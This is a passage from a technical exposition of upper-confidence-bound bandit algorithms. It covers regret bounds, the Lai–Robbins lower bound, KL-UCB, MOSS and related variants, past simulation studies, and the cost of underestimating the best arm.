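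Too large a bonus also increases regret, though less dramatically. Wang and colleagues treat widths of the form f_t/√N_i, where f_t can be any slowly growing function. If f_t² stays above 2σ² log t by some constant factor, and f_t grows clearly more slowly than √t, then the regret is close to f_T² Σ 1/Δ_i in the long run. Past the threshold, regret therefore rises in proportion to ρ. UCB1 uses ρ = 2, which is four times the threshold of 1/2, so its regret is about four times what a value just above 1/2 would give. Jun and colleagues' learner uses a width of 3σ√(log t / N_i), which gives ρ = 2.25 for rewards between 0 and 1 and about an eighth more regret than UCB1. If f_t grows as fast as √t, the widths never shrink enough for the learner to settle on the best arm, and the regret is linear again.

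A larger bonus than regret alone would justify can reduce the bias in the arms' sample averages. These averages are too low in expectation because the learner tends to stop pulling an arm after bad luck and keep pulling it after good luck, so further pulls correct overestimates more than underestimates. Wang and colleagues show that this bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks like 1/f_T. For the worse arm in the example, their formula gives a bias of about a tenth of a standard error after a million rounds of UCB1. That is small, but reducing it noticeably would take a much longer run, since f_T grows only like √(log T).

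### The simulations of 2002

Auer and colleagues tested their algorithms on seven problems with Bernoulli arms. Three of them had two arms:

- means of 0.9 and 0.6;
- means of 0.9 and 0.8;
- means of 0.55 and 0.45.

The other four had ten arms:

- one arm at 0.9 and nine at 0.6;
- one at 0.9, three at 0.8, three at 0.7 and three at 0.6;
- one at 0.9 and nine at 0.8;
- one at 0.55 and nine at 0.45.

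The results are the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm pulled the best arm, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each.

The theorem gives little information at this scale. With one arm at 0.9 and nine at 0.8, it guarantees that UCB1's regret after 100,000 rounds is at most about 8,290, while the worst possible regret is 10,000. The experiments therefore tested whether these methods perform better than their proven bounds.

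Most of the comparison was not about UCB1 itself. Auer and colleagues found that a variant, UCB1-TUNED, did substantially better in essentially all of their experiments. It replaces UCB1's width by

√( (log t / N_i) · min{1/4, V_i} ),

where V_i is the variance of the rewards seen from arm i plus √(2 log t / N_i), an upper confidence bound on the arm's true variance. The 1/4 is the largest variance a Bernoulli arm can have. They compared it with UCB2, which pulls the chosen arm in longer and longer blocks, and with ε-greedy with a decreasing ε.

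An ε-greedy algorithm with the best settings performed best on almost every problem. The exceptions were the ten-arm problem with three levels of inferior arms and the one with nine inferior arms, each with a mean reward of 0.45. Auer and colleagues attribute this to ε-greedy using as many random pulls on a very bad arm as on a nearly optimal one. This explanation fits the first exception better than the second, where all the inferior arms are equally bad.

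UCB1-TUNED performed about as well as well-tuned ε-greedy in most cases, and its results hardly changed between problems with low and high reward variance. UCB2 was always slightly worse than UCB1-TUNED.

The comparison favored ε-greedy, whose schedule has two parameters, c and d. Auer and colleagues set d to the true difference between the best and second-best means, which a real learner doesn't know. They found no value of c that worked reasonably on all seven problems, so they searched for a good one on each problem separately. With a poorly chosen c, the results got worse quickly, except on the problem with nine arms at 0.8. UCB2 needed one parameter, which they fixed at 0.001 for all later experiments after tuning it on a single problem, and UCB1-TUNED needed none. On this evidence, the UCB variants are the safer choice for someone who has to pick an algorithm before seeing the problem.

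Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for UCB1-TUNED, and later work on small bonuses explains why. The UCB1-TUNED bonus is at most √(log t / (4N_i)), which corresponds to ρ = 1/4, half the critical value. The argument with a Bernoulli arm and a constant arm needs only an upper limit on the Bernoulli arm's bonus, so it also applies to UCB1-TUNED. When the gap between the two arms is small enough, the expected regret grows nearly as fast as √T, so no logarithmic bound can hold for all rewards between 0 and 1.

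Auer and colleagues simulated each problem 100 times, which was too few to reveal this weakness. With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the bad start in that argument has a probability below one in a million. For runs of that length, the weakness may not matter much in practice.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs very little about the arms, but three assumptions do real work, and each enters at an identifiable step.

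The means must stay fixed because the proof compares an average of old rewards with the current mean, and this comparison is meaningless if the mean has changed. UCB1 would also be slow to detect a change. After a million rounds in the example, it pulls the worse arm only about once in 5,000 rounds, so if that arm became the better one, thousands of rounds could pass before UCB1 pulled it again.

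UCB's logarithmic regret guarantee fails if the rewards can depend on which arm the learner is about to pull. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a sequence of rewards that gives any deterministic algorithm, including UCB1, regret of at least T/2 over T rounds. Whenever the algorithm is about to pull arm 1, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Whenever it is about to pull any other arm, arm 1 gives 1 and all the others give 0. The learner receives no reward, while arms 1 and 2 together give T, so one of them gives at least T/2.

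The learner must also know the noise scale σ, or an upper bound on it, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the 1/t⁴ bound only if the confidence width is large enough for the noise. For σ-sub-Gaussian rewards, the condition ρ > 1/2 becomes ρ > 2σ². UCB1's ρ = 2 easily satisfies this when σ = 1/2 and is exactly on the boundary when σ = 1. It is too small when σ > 1, so running UCB1 on such rewards without rescaling them leads to rare failures that add a lot of regret.

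Auer and colleagues proposed UCB1-NORMAL, a version for normal rewards that estimates their unknown variances from the data. Its regret is also logarithmic, with a leading term of 256 (log T) Σ σ_i²/Δ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of arm i, but their proof relies on two bounds on the tails of standard distributions that they could check only numerically. When rewards have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, the plain average is too sensitive to extreme values. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that logarithmic regret is still possible if the rewards have a finite variance and the learner replaces the average with a less sensitive estimate.

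Finally, this proof requires the learner to observe the rewards as the arms generated them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of those rewards is likely to be from the arm's true mean. If someone changes the rewards before the learner sees them, the averages settle around other values, and the same reasoning shows only that the learner rarely pulls arms that appear worse.

### Computer-checked proofs

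Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, prove regret bounds for UCB and for the strategy of sampling every arm equally and then committing to the best one. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so a theorem that passes is correct as stated. They also had to prove things that papers on bandits usually take for granted, such as the existence of a probability space on which an algorithm and its arms can interact for an unlimited number of rounds. The width defined in *LeanBandits.UCB*, the file that contains the algorithm, has an adjustable constant c, so it covers a family of UCB algorithms with different amounts of exploration.

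A second project is much less convincing. *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2026) uses a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove a theorem that has the form of a logarithmic regret bound. But the theorem assumes the main steps of the argument, including the bound on the probability of pulling an inferior arm that has already been pulled many times. It also assumes that every arm has a positive gap. The best arm's gap is zero by definition, so the theorem, though correctly checked, applies to no bandit problem.

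## How low can regret go, and which UCB variants come closest?

In the example with means 0.6 and 0.5, UCB1's regret after a million rounds is roughly 250, and its theorem guarantees at most 1,105. Another algorithm might have a regret of 100, or even 10. The 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins that introduced upper confidence bounds also established how low regret can go.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

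No positive lower bound on regret for a given problem can apply to every algorithm, because an algorithm that always pulls arm A has zero regret when A is the best arm. Lai and Robbins excluded such algorithms with a condition now called consistency. An algorithm is consistent on a class of problems if, on every problem in the class, its regret grows more slowly than T^p for every p > 0. UCB1 is consistent because its regret grows at most logarithmically in T, which is slower than any positive power of T. The greedy algorithm and ε-greedy with a constant ε are not consistent.

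The bound also needs a measure of how hard it is to tell two reward distributions apart. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of values, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The logarithm is the evidence that a single observation x provides for P over Q, and the sum is the average evidence per observation when P is the true distribution. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same, and KL(P, Q) generally differs from KL(Q, P). For two Bernoulli distributions with means p and q, it is

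kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and for two normal distributions with the same σ, it is (p − q)²/(2σ²).

For Bernoulli arms, Lai and Robbins proved that under any consistent algorithm, every inferior arm i satisfies

lim inf E[N_i(T)] / log T ≥ 1/kl(μ_i, μ⋆) as T → ∞.

In long runs, the learner must pull each suboptimal arm i at least about (log T)/kl(μ_i, μ⋆) times. Multiplying each arm's count by its gap Δ_i and summing gives a regret of at least about (log T) Σ Δ_i/kl(μ_i, μ⋆).

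In the example, kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, so a single pull of the worse arm provides little evidence. With T = 1,000,000, the bound is 13.8/0.0204, or about 677 pulls, for a regret of about 68. UCB1's guarantee of 1,105 is 16 times as large, and the 276 that its regret approaches in long runs is four times as large.

The 68 is the leading term of a limit, and an algorithm can have lower regret at a particular horizon. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018), in *KL-UCB-switch*, point out that the best possible pull count also has a negative term of order log log T. For Bernoulli arms, the main part of their algorithm's bound is (log T − log log T)/kl, which is 548 pulls in the example, and the bound also includes a constant. They use the log log T term to explain why good algorithms in simulations often have less regret than the "lower bound" drawn on the same plot.

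Burnetas and Katehakis extended the result to much broader classes of distributions in 1996, replacing kl(μ_i, μ⋆) with the smallest divergence between arm i's distribution and any distribution in the class with a mean above μ⋆. The choice of class can matter a great deal. Suppose the worse arm always pays 0.5, and the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Among distributions with a mean of 0.6, the hardest to distinguish from this arm pays 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise. The divergence is log(1/0.8) = 0.223, eleven times the Bernoulli value. About 62 pulls are then enough, because a long run of identical rewards is strong evidence against any distribution that sometimes pays 1.

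### Two worlds that look the same

The proof compares the actual problem with one in which the inferior arm is the best. In world 1, arm A has mean 0.6 and arm B has mean 0.5. In world 2, A is unchanged but B has mean 0.61. A's rewards have the same distribution in both, so only pulls of B can help tell the worlds apart.

Suppose a learner permanently drops B if B's first 100 rewards average 0.5 or less. This looks sensible in world 1, but in world 2 the learner drops B in about 1.6% of runs. In each of those runs it loses 0.01 in every remaining round, so its regret in world 2 is linear and the algorithm is not consistent.

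*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives a short general proof. Let Z be the share of rounds in which the learner pulls B, and let E₁ and E₂ be the expectations in the two worlds.

1. Each pull of B contributes kl(0.5, 0.61) to the divergence between the data of the two worlds, and each pull of A contributes nothing. The total divergence is therefore E₁[N_B(T)] · kl(0.5, 0.61).
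2. A quantity calculated from the data cannot distinguish the worlds better than the data themselves. Since Z is such a quantity, kl(E₁[Z], E₂[Z]) is at most the total in step 1.
3. For any x and y between 0 and 1, kl(x, y) is at least (1 − x) log(1/(1 − y)) − log 2. Here 1 − y is E₂[N_A(T)]/T, the expected share of rounds that go to A in world 2.
4. If the algorithm is consistent, E₁[Z] tends to 0, because B is inferior in world 1. In world 2, A is inferior, so E₂[N_A(T)] grows more slowly than T^p for every p > 0. The logarithm in step 3 is then at least (1 − p) log T for large T.

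Together, these steps show that E₁[N_B(T)] is at least about (1 − p)(log T)/kl(0.5, 0.61). We can make p as small as we like and B's mean in world 2 as close to 0.6 as we like, so the Lai–Robbins bound follows.

Salomon and colleagues weaken the condition by allowing regret to grow like T^α, for some fixed α below 1, and prove that this multiplies the minimum number of pulls by 1 − α. If regret only has to grow more slowly than T, they show that there is no logarithmic lower bound.

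The bound above applies only to infinitely long runs, because consistency is defined for them. *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) gives a finite-horizon version that replaces consistency with a bound on the algorithm's worst-case regret. For normal rewards with σ = 1, if the worst-case regret is W, each inferior arm must add roughly 2 log(T/W)/Δ_i to the regret. With W near √(KT), this is about log(T/K)/Δ_i, or half the Lai–Robbins value when K is small. Low worst-case regret therefore limits how well an algorithm can do on ordinary problems.

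### KL-UCB

UCB1 loses its factor of four mostly because it uses an error probability of 1/t⁴ (ρ = 2) when 1/t (ρ = 1/2) is almost enough. For normal rewards, this is the only thing that needs fixing. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) proves that, with two normal arms, setting ρ exactly at the threshold 2σ² still gives logarithmic regret. In long runs the regret is 2σ²(log T)/Δ, which is the Lai–Robbins bound for normal rewards.

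Bernoulli rewards leave more to gain. Hoeffding's inequality uses σ = 1/2 for every reward between 0 and 1, but a Bernoulli arm with mean 0.05 has a standard deviation of only 0.22. The KL-UCB algorithm, which Garivier and Cappé (2011) analysed in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, uses a sharper inequality. For n Bernoulli rewards with mean μ, the probability that their average is x or less, for any x < μ, is at most exp(−n·kl(x, μ)). Setting this equal to 1/t gives the index of arm i:

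the largest q between 0 and 1 for which N_i(t) · kl(X̄_i, q) ≤ log t.

UCB1 adds a width to an arm's average reward, while KL-UCB uses the largest mean q whose divergence from that average is at most (log t)/N_i. There is no formula for this q, but a few steps of Newton's method find it.

The learner from the earlier example had 80 pulls of arm A with average 0.6 and 20 pulls of arm B with average 0.5. Its indices after 100 rounds are:

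| Rule | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Hoeffding width with error probability 1/t | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| KL-UCB | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Most of the reduction comes from the larger error probability. The divergence matters much more when averages are close to 0 or 1. After 10,000 rounds, an arm with 200 pulls and an average of 0.05 has an index of 0.20 under the Hoeffding rule in the second row and 0.14 under KL-UCB.

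KL-UCB's index is never above that of the Hoeffding rule with the same error probability, because kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)² (Pinsker's inequality). The two sides of this inequality are nearly equal when both means are close to 1/2, so the Hoeffding rule with ρ = 1/2 would have a long-run regret of about 69 in the example, against the optimal 68.

KL-UCB reaches the lower bound for Bernoulli arms. In a long run, a suboptimal arm i's average is close to μ_i, and the best arm's index is close to μ⋆ and rarely below it. The learner therefore pulls arm i only while μ⋆ is inside arm i's confidence interval, that is, while N_i · kl(μ_i, μ⋆) ≤ log t. The pulls stop at (log T)/kl(μ_i, μ⋆), the number Lai and Robbins proved necessary.

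Garivier and Cappé prove their theorem with slightly more exploration, using log t + 3 log log t in place of log t, because their bound on the probability of underestimating the best arm has extra logarithmic factors. They recommend omitting the 3 log log t term in practice. They could also have proved the theorem with (1 + ε) log t for any ε > 0, which for ε = 0.1 exceeds log t + 3 log log t only after about 2 × 10⁶⁵ rounds.

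KL-UCB's guarantee covers all rewards between 0 and 1. The function exp(λx) is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its end points. Taking expectations for a reward X with mean μ gives E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μ·exp(λ), with equality when X is Bernoulli. Concentration bounds derived from E[exp(λX)] for Bernoulli rewards therefore hold for all other rewards in this range with the same mean. But if the rewards are not Bernoulli, the lower bound may be well below KL-UCB's regret, as with the arm whose reward is always 0.5.

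The method also works for other families of distributions, including some with unbounded rewards, using a different divergence for each. The divergence is x/y − 1 − log(x/y) for exponentially distributed rewards and y − x + x log(x/y) for Poisson rewards.

### The comparison of 2011

Garivier and Cappé compared KL-UCB with five other algorithms over 20,000 rounds. They ran each simulation 50,000 times because they had found that 1,000 runs or fewer gave unreliable results and made UCB1-TUNED in particular look better than it was. One of the five was basic UCB with ρ = 1/2, which made it a much stronger baseline than UCB1. The other four were UCB1-TUNED; MOSS and UCB-V, two UCB variants described below; and DMED, which keeps a list of the arms that could still be best and pulls those.

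The first problem had two Bernoulli arms with means 0.9 and 0.8. In theory, KL-UCB should pull the worse arm about 22.5 log T times and UCB 50 log T times, which comes to 223 and 495 pulls by the end. KL-UCB performed best, but by less than this ratio suggests, and its pull count stayed well below the theoretical value. Most of the algorithms pulled the worse arm about 300 times. UCB1-TUNED was only slightly worse than KL-UCB on average but much less predictable.

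The second problem imitated internet advertising, where few visitors click. The best of ten arms had mean 0.1, and the others had means 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with three arms at each value. Here the Lai–Robbins bound is 17.4 log T, while UCB with ρ = 1/2 has a long-run regret of 65.4 log T. KL-UCB's regret was level with the lower bound, and it beat UCB by more than on the first problem. The variant KL-UCB+, which replaces log t with log(t/N_i), had even lower regret on average, but its worst runs made Garivier and Cappé suspect that it was too risky.

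The third problem had five arms with exponential rewards, cut off at 10. KL-UCB, UCB and MOSS were clearly suboptimal because they allow for rewards as spread out as a coin flip between 0 and 10. UCB1-TUNED, which estimates the variance, did far better. Only a version of KL-UCB that uses the divergence for exponential rewards matched it.

Garivier and Cappé conclude that KL-UCB is the only method that always beat basic UCB. That holds for these three problems, and the third also shows how much performance KL-UCB can lose when its divergence does not fit the rewards. The paper reports the results in plots, so the exact differences in regret are hard to recover.

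### The worst problem for a given horizon

The Lai–Robbins bound holds the means fixed as T grows. For a fixed T, the minimax regret is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee whatever the means are. It is of order √(KT).

To see why, suppose one arm is better than the others by Δ. Detecting this takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls of each arm, but T rounds allow an average of only T/K pulls per arm. If Δ is about √(K/T), the learner gets enough evidence only near the end of the run. By then it has lost Δ in a large share of the rounds, for a total regret of order T·√(K/T) = √(KT). The learner loses less per round if the gap is smaller and detects the better arm sooner if it is larger.

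Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues quote a lower bound of min{√(KT), T}/20 on the worst-case regret of any algorithm with K arms and T rounds. For two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 71, and it applies to problems where the gap between the arms' mean rewards is around 0.001.

UCB1's gap-free bound is of order √(KT log T), which is larger than √(KT) by a factor of √(log T), or about 3.7 at a million rounds. *Optimally Confident UCB* (Lattimore, 2015) reports that UCB's worst-case regret does grow like √(KT log T), so a tighter proof could not remove the extra factor.

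### How MOSS removes the logarithm

Audibert and Bubeck (2009), in *Minimax Policies for Adversarial and Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor with an algorithm called MOSS, for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case". Its index is

X̄_i + √( max{log(T/(K·N_i)), 0} / N_i ).

This index resembles the one Lai used in 1987, which has log(T/N_i) in the numerator, but it also divides by K inside the logarithm. With two arms and a million rounds, the numerator is 8.5 for an arm with 100 pulls, 3.9 after 10,000 pulls and 0 from 500,000 pulls onwards. In UCB1, log t is close to 13.8 for most of the run, whatever the pull count.

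The bonus can safely disappear after T/K pulls because the arm's average is by then typically within about √(K/T) of its mean. If the learner still ranks two arms wrongly, their means probably differ by no more than that. The mistake then adds about √(K/T) regret per round, or √(KT) over the whole run, which is unavoidable under the minimax lower bound.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that MOSS's regret is, up to a constant factor, at most the smaller of √(KT) and (K/Δ) log(TΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest gap. At the critical gap of about √(K/T), the quantity inside the logarithm is about 1, so no log T factor remains.

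The constants in the proven bounds are too loose to show MOSS's advantage over UCB1 at ordinary horizons. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) lists worst-case bounds of 49√(KT) for MOSS and 10√((K − 1)T log T) for UCB1. With two arms and a million rounds, these are about 69,300 and 37,200, so MOSS has the weaker guarantee. Its bound becomes smaller than UCB1's only after more than 10²⁰ rounds.

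MOSS can also be much worse than UCB. Lattimore's 2018 paper gives an example with K arms and K³ rounds, where the second-best arm has a gap of 1/K and all the others have a gap of 1. MOSS quickly rules out the arms with a gap of 1, leaving two to compare. Telling those two apart takes about K² pulls of each, but after K² pulls T/(K·N_i) is 1 and MOSS's bonus is zero. MOSS therefore picks the wrong arm too often, and its regret is of order K², compared with K log K for UCB. According to Lattimore, the failure becomes extreme in practice only with about 1,000 arms.

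### Optimal in both senses

KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for Bernoulli arms, but its worst-case regret has an extra logarithmic factor. MOSS has the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor, but does poorly on some particular problems. Much of the later work changed the quantity inside the logarithm in the confidence bound to achieve both guarantees.

| Algorithm | Inside the logarithm | Needs T in advance |
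|---|---|---|
| UCB1, KL-UCB | t | No |
| Lai's 1987 rule | T/N_i | Yes |
| MOSS | T/(K·N_i) | Yes |
| Optimally confident UCB | ψT/t, with ψ ≥ 2 | Yes |
| ADA-UCB | T/(K_i·N_i) | Yes |

Lattimore's optimally confident UCB of 2015 has a bonus that shrinks over the run even for an arm the learner is not pulling, whereas UCB1's bonus for such an arm grows. Optimally confident UCB has worst-case regret of order √(KT), and on any fixed problem its regret is logarithmic, though not with the best constant.

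The same paper refutes Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's conjecture that the best possible regret might be of order Σ (1/Δ_i) log(T/H), where H is the sum of 1/Δ_j² over the inferior arms. A single arm with a very small gap would make H very large and so reduce the regret from all the other arms, which is hard to believe. Lattimore's counterexample has K² rounds, one inferior arm with a gap of 1/K, and a gap of 1/2 for every other inferior arm. The conjecture gives a regret of order K for this problem, but he proves that any algorithm that also does well on similar problems must have regret of order K log K.

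Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, were the first to prove both kinds of optimality for one algorithm. Their kl-UCB++ uses KL-UCB's divergence ball with a slightly enlarged version of MOSS's log(T/(K·N_i)), so the bonus disappears after T/K pulls, as in MOSS. Both guarantees hold for Bernoulli rewards, normal rewards with known variance and similar one-parameter families. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case guarantee still holds, but the long-run constant is no longer the best possible.

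Lattimore's ADA-UCB, from the 2018 paper, has a third property that MOSS lacks. On every problem with normal rewards, at every horizon, its regret stays within a constant factor of UCB's guarantee. ADA-UCB replaces the number of arms K with an effective number K_i, the sum over all arms j of min{1, √(N_j/N_i)}. Arms pulled much less often than arm i therefore add little to K_i. In the example where MOSS fails, K_i is about 2 for the two contenders, so their bonuses last long enough for the learner to tell them apart. However, each arm's index depends on the pull counts of all the other arms. Lattimore left open whether an index calculated only from an arm's own data could have all three properties.

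KL-UCB-switch, by Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues, extends double optimality to all reward distributions between 0 and 1. It uses a KL index, based on the full distribution of the arm's rewards, for the first (T/K)^(1/5) pulls of an arm and MOSS's index after that. Its worst-case regret is at most 23√(KT) + K − 1. With two arms and a million rounds, the switch comes after only 13 pulls of an arm. In the example with means 0.6 and 0.5, a run would need about 10¹⁷ rounds for the KL index to govern all of the roughly (log T)/kl pulls of the worse arm. The theorem is correct, but its long-run guarantee describes runs too long to carry out in practice. The paper's simulations used an empirically tuned version of the algorithm.

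Being optimal in both senses is harder without knowing T. The usual approach is to restart the algorithm with a longer assumed horizon each time the old one runs out. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues explain that this fails here because √T and log T regret need different restart schedules, and restarts worsen the constant in front of the logarithm. They designed a separate anytime version instead. An earlier anytime algorithm, analyzed in Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Anytime Optimally Confident UCB Algorithm* (2016), came within a factor of √(log log T) of the minimax rate. That factor is about 1.6 at a million rounds.

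*On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) studies whether ordinary statistical methods work on data collected by a bandit algorithm, which matters if the arms are treatments in a clinical trial. The usual confidence intervals are valid if the algorithm is stable, meaning that each arm's pull count, divided by some non-random number that depends on T, tends to 1 as T grows. UCB1 is stable, but Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS, ADA-UCB, optimally confident UCB, kl-UCB++, KL-UCB-switch and several relatives are not. In their simulations, the arms' average rewards under these algorithms were not even approximately normally distributed. Nobody knows yet whether an algorithm can be both stable and minimax optimal.

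Randomized algorithms are now close to the same targets. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) presents an algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins bound, stays within a constant factor of UCB's guarantee on every problem, and is within a factor of √(log K) of the minimax rate. These results all concern expected regret, but *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) notes that algorithms with the best expected regret can still have very large losses in a non-negligible share of runs.

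### Using the observed variance

KL-UCB exploits the fact that a Bernoulli arm's variance follows from its mean. For other rewards, the learner can estimate the variance from the data. UCB1-TUNED does this without a safety margin large enough for a logarithmic guarantee. UCB-V, by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári, adds the missing margin. Izri, Groz and Maniu (2026), in *UCB-min*, write its index for rewards between 0 and b as

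X̄_i + √( 2c·V_i·log t / N_i ) + 3c·b·log t / N_i,

where V_i is the observed variance of arm i and c = 1.2. The form comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance as well as the range. The first term has Hoeffding's shape, with the observed variance in place of the worst possible one. The second protects against an observed variance that is too small, for instance because the arm has not yet produced any of its rare large rewards.

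UCB-V's regret is at most about 10 (log T) Σ (σ_i²/Δ_i + 2b), where σ_i² is the variance of arm i, compared with 8b² (log T) Σ 1/Δ_i for UCB1. For one inferior arm with b = 1, a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, the bounds are 21 log T and 80 log T. In *Tuning bandit algorithms in stochastic environments*, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2007) found that the variance estimates help most when the inferior arms have low variance. This is consistent with the bound, which depends on the variances of the inferior arms but not on the best arm's.

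The safety margin is expensive at first. After 10,000 rounds, the widths for b = 1 are:

| Pulls of the arm | UCB1 | UCB-V, variance 0.25 | UCB-V, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

At 100 pulls, the second term alone adds 0.33, so a low variance hardly helps. Garivier and Cappé attribute UCB-V's disappointing results in their simulations to this term. An inferior arm receives only about log T pulls, so (log t)/N_i never becomes negligible for it.

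Izri and colleagues propose UCB-min, which uses the smaller of the UCB1 and UCB-V widths for each arm. Both widths give valid upper bounds, so the smaller one does too, with a slightly higher probability of error. They prove that the regret from each arm is within a constant factor of the better of the two guarantees when c is at least 4, but for the usual c = 1.2 they can prove only that it is bounded by the sum of the two. In their experiments on synthetic data, a simulated tutoring task and recommendations of films and games, UCB-min consistently stayed close to the better of the two algorithms. They also found that setting b much too high inflates all the bonuses and gives almost linear regret. This is a practical problem because the true range of rewards is often unknown.

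### Better inequalities, better widths

Like (α, ψ)-UCB, these algorithms use an inequality that bounds the error of an average to set a confidence width. A sharper inequality gives a narrower width and less exploration. Foster and Rakhlin show that the argument limiting the loss from each optimistic pull works for any valid confidence intervals, so only the inequality has to change between algorithms.

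Garivier and Cappé also tested an algorithm that uses the exact binomial distribution instead of the KL inequality. This distribution gives the narrowest possible bound for Bernoulli rewards, but the algorithm improved only slightly on KL-UCB, and the two often made the same choices.

The UCB approach also works when pulling one arm gives information about others. In a linear bandit, each arm has d known features, x, and its mean is the inner product x·θ with a shared unknown vector θ. The learner estimates θ by least squares and replaces the interval around each mean with an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has explored often and wide in the others. An arm's optimistic value is the largest x·θ over all θ in the ellipsoid, which equals x·θ̂ + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V is the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over all past pulls (usually plus a small multiple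 of the identity matrix) and β sets the confidence level. If every arm has its own feature, V is a diagonal matrix of pull counts, and the bonus reduces to β/√N_i, the familiar UCB form. With shared features, each pull narrows the bounds of many arms, and the regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms.

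## What happens when UCB underestimates the best arm?

A UCB learner is slow to correct an underestimate because it does not pull the underestimated arm again until the arm's bonus, which grows only like √(log t), is large enough. Overestimates are corrected quickly, since the learner pulls the overestimated arm and collects new rewards from it.

### How long an underestimated arm waits

Consider the learner that Jun and colleagues studied, whose width is 3σ·√(log t / N_i). Suppose an arm has N pulls and an average that is D below the leader's, and the leader has so many pulls that its own width is negligible. The learner returns to the neglected arm when the arm's width reaches D. Setting 3σ·√(log t / N) = D and solving for t gives

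t = exp( N·D² / (9σ²) ).

Doubling N squares this number. With σ = 1/2, the arm returns at about the following rounds:

| Pulls so far | D = 0.4 | D = 0.6 | D = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 55 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 35 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 1,200 | 8.9 million | 2.3 trillion |

If the round in the table has already passed, the learner retries the arm at once. With N = 50, a shortfall of 0.4 causes no wait, because an arm can't have 50 pulls before round 50 and the round in the table is earlier than that. With a shortfall of 0.8, the learner doesn't retry the arm until about round 1.5 million.

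Suppose the best arm has mean 0.95 and the leader has mean 0.9, but the best arm's first 50 rewards average only 0.1. The learner loses 0.05 per round until round 1.5 million, or about 75,000 in total. Overestimating an arm by a similar amount leads to a much smaller loss. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds an arm with mean 0.1 has 50 pulls and an average of 0.9, while the leader's mean is 0.5. The arm's average falls far enough for the learner to return to the leader after about 210 more pulls, which lose 0.4 each, or 84 in total.

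Once the learner returns to an underestimated arm, its estimate of the arm can recover quickly. If the new reward lies above the midpoint between the arm's average and the leader's, the return round moves earlier, and the learner pulls the arm again immediately. In the example, a reward of 0.95 moves the return round from 1.5 million to 1.1 million, which has already passed. But a reward of 0 would move it to about 2.1 million, and the learner would not pull the arm for another 600,000 rounds.

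### How often honest rewards cause a long wait

The best arm's mean is at least as high as the leader's, so the best arm falls D behind only if its average is about D or more below its own mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−N·D²/(2σ²)) after N pulls. If the shortfall is large enough to keep the arm out until round t, then N·D² = 9σ² log t, and the probability is at most

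exp(−4.5 log t) = 1/t^4.5.

For the wait until round 1.5 million, this is less than 10⁻²⁷.

With a general width √(ρ log t / N), the same calculation gives 1/t^(ρ/(2σ²)). This is 1/t⁴ for UCB1 on rewards between 0 and 1, and 1/t at the threshold ρ = 2σ². For smaller ρ, it shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

If UCB underestimates the best arm and doesn't return to it until round t, its regret can be proportional to t. If the probability of such a delay falls faster than 1/t, long delays add little to the expected regret. If it falls more slowly, the longest delays account for most of the expected regret, which grows as a power of T. This is why Salomon and colleagues could build a problem on which UCB with ρ below 1/2 has regret of roughly T^(1−2ρ).

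The calculation is a heuristic because it treats one value of N at a time. Later work proves that it gives the right exponent for normal rewards.

### Heavy tails

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound exactly, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. For normal rewards with known variance, and for many other continuous distributions, they proved that such an algorithm satisfies

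P( R > x ) ≈ 1/x

for every x between a small power of T and a constant fraction of T, where R is the regret of a single run. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides tends to 1, so the result ignores constants and logarithmic factors. If the probability were exactly 1/x, runs that lose between 1,000 and 10,000 would contribute as much to the expected regret as runs that lose between 10,000 and 100,000.

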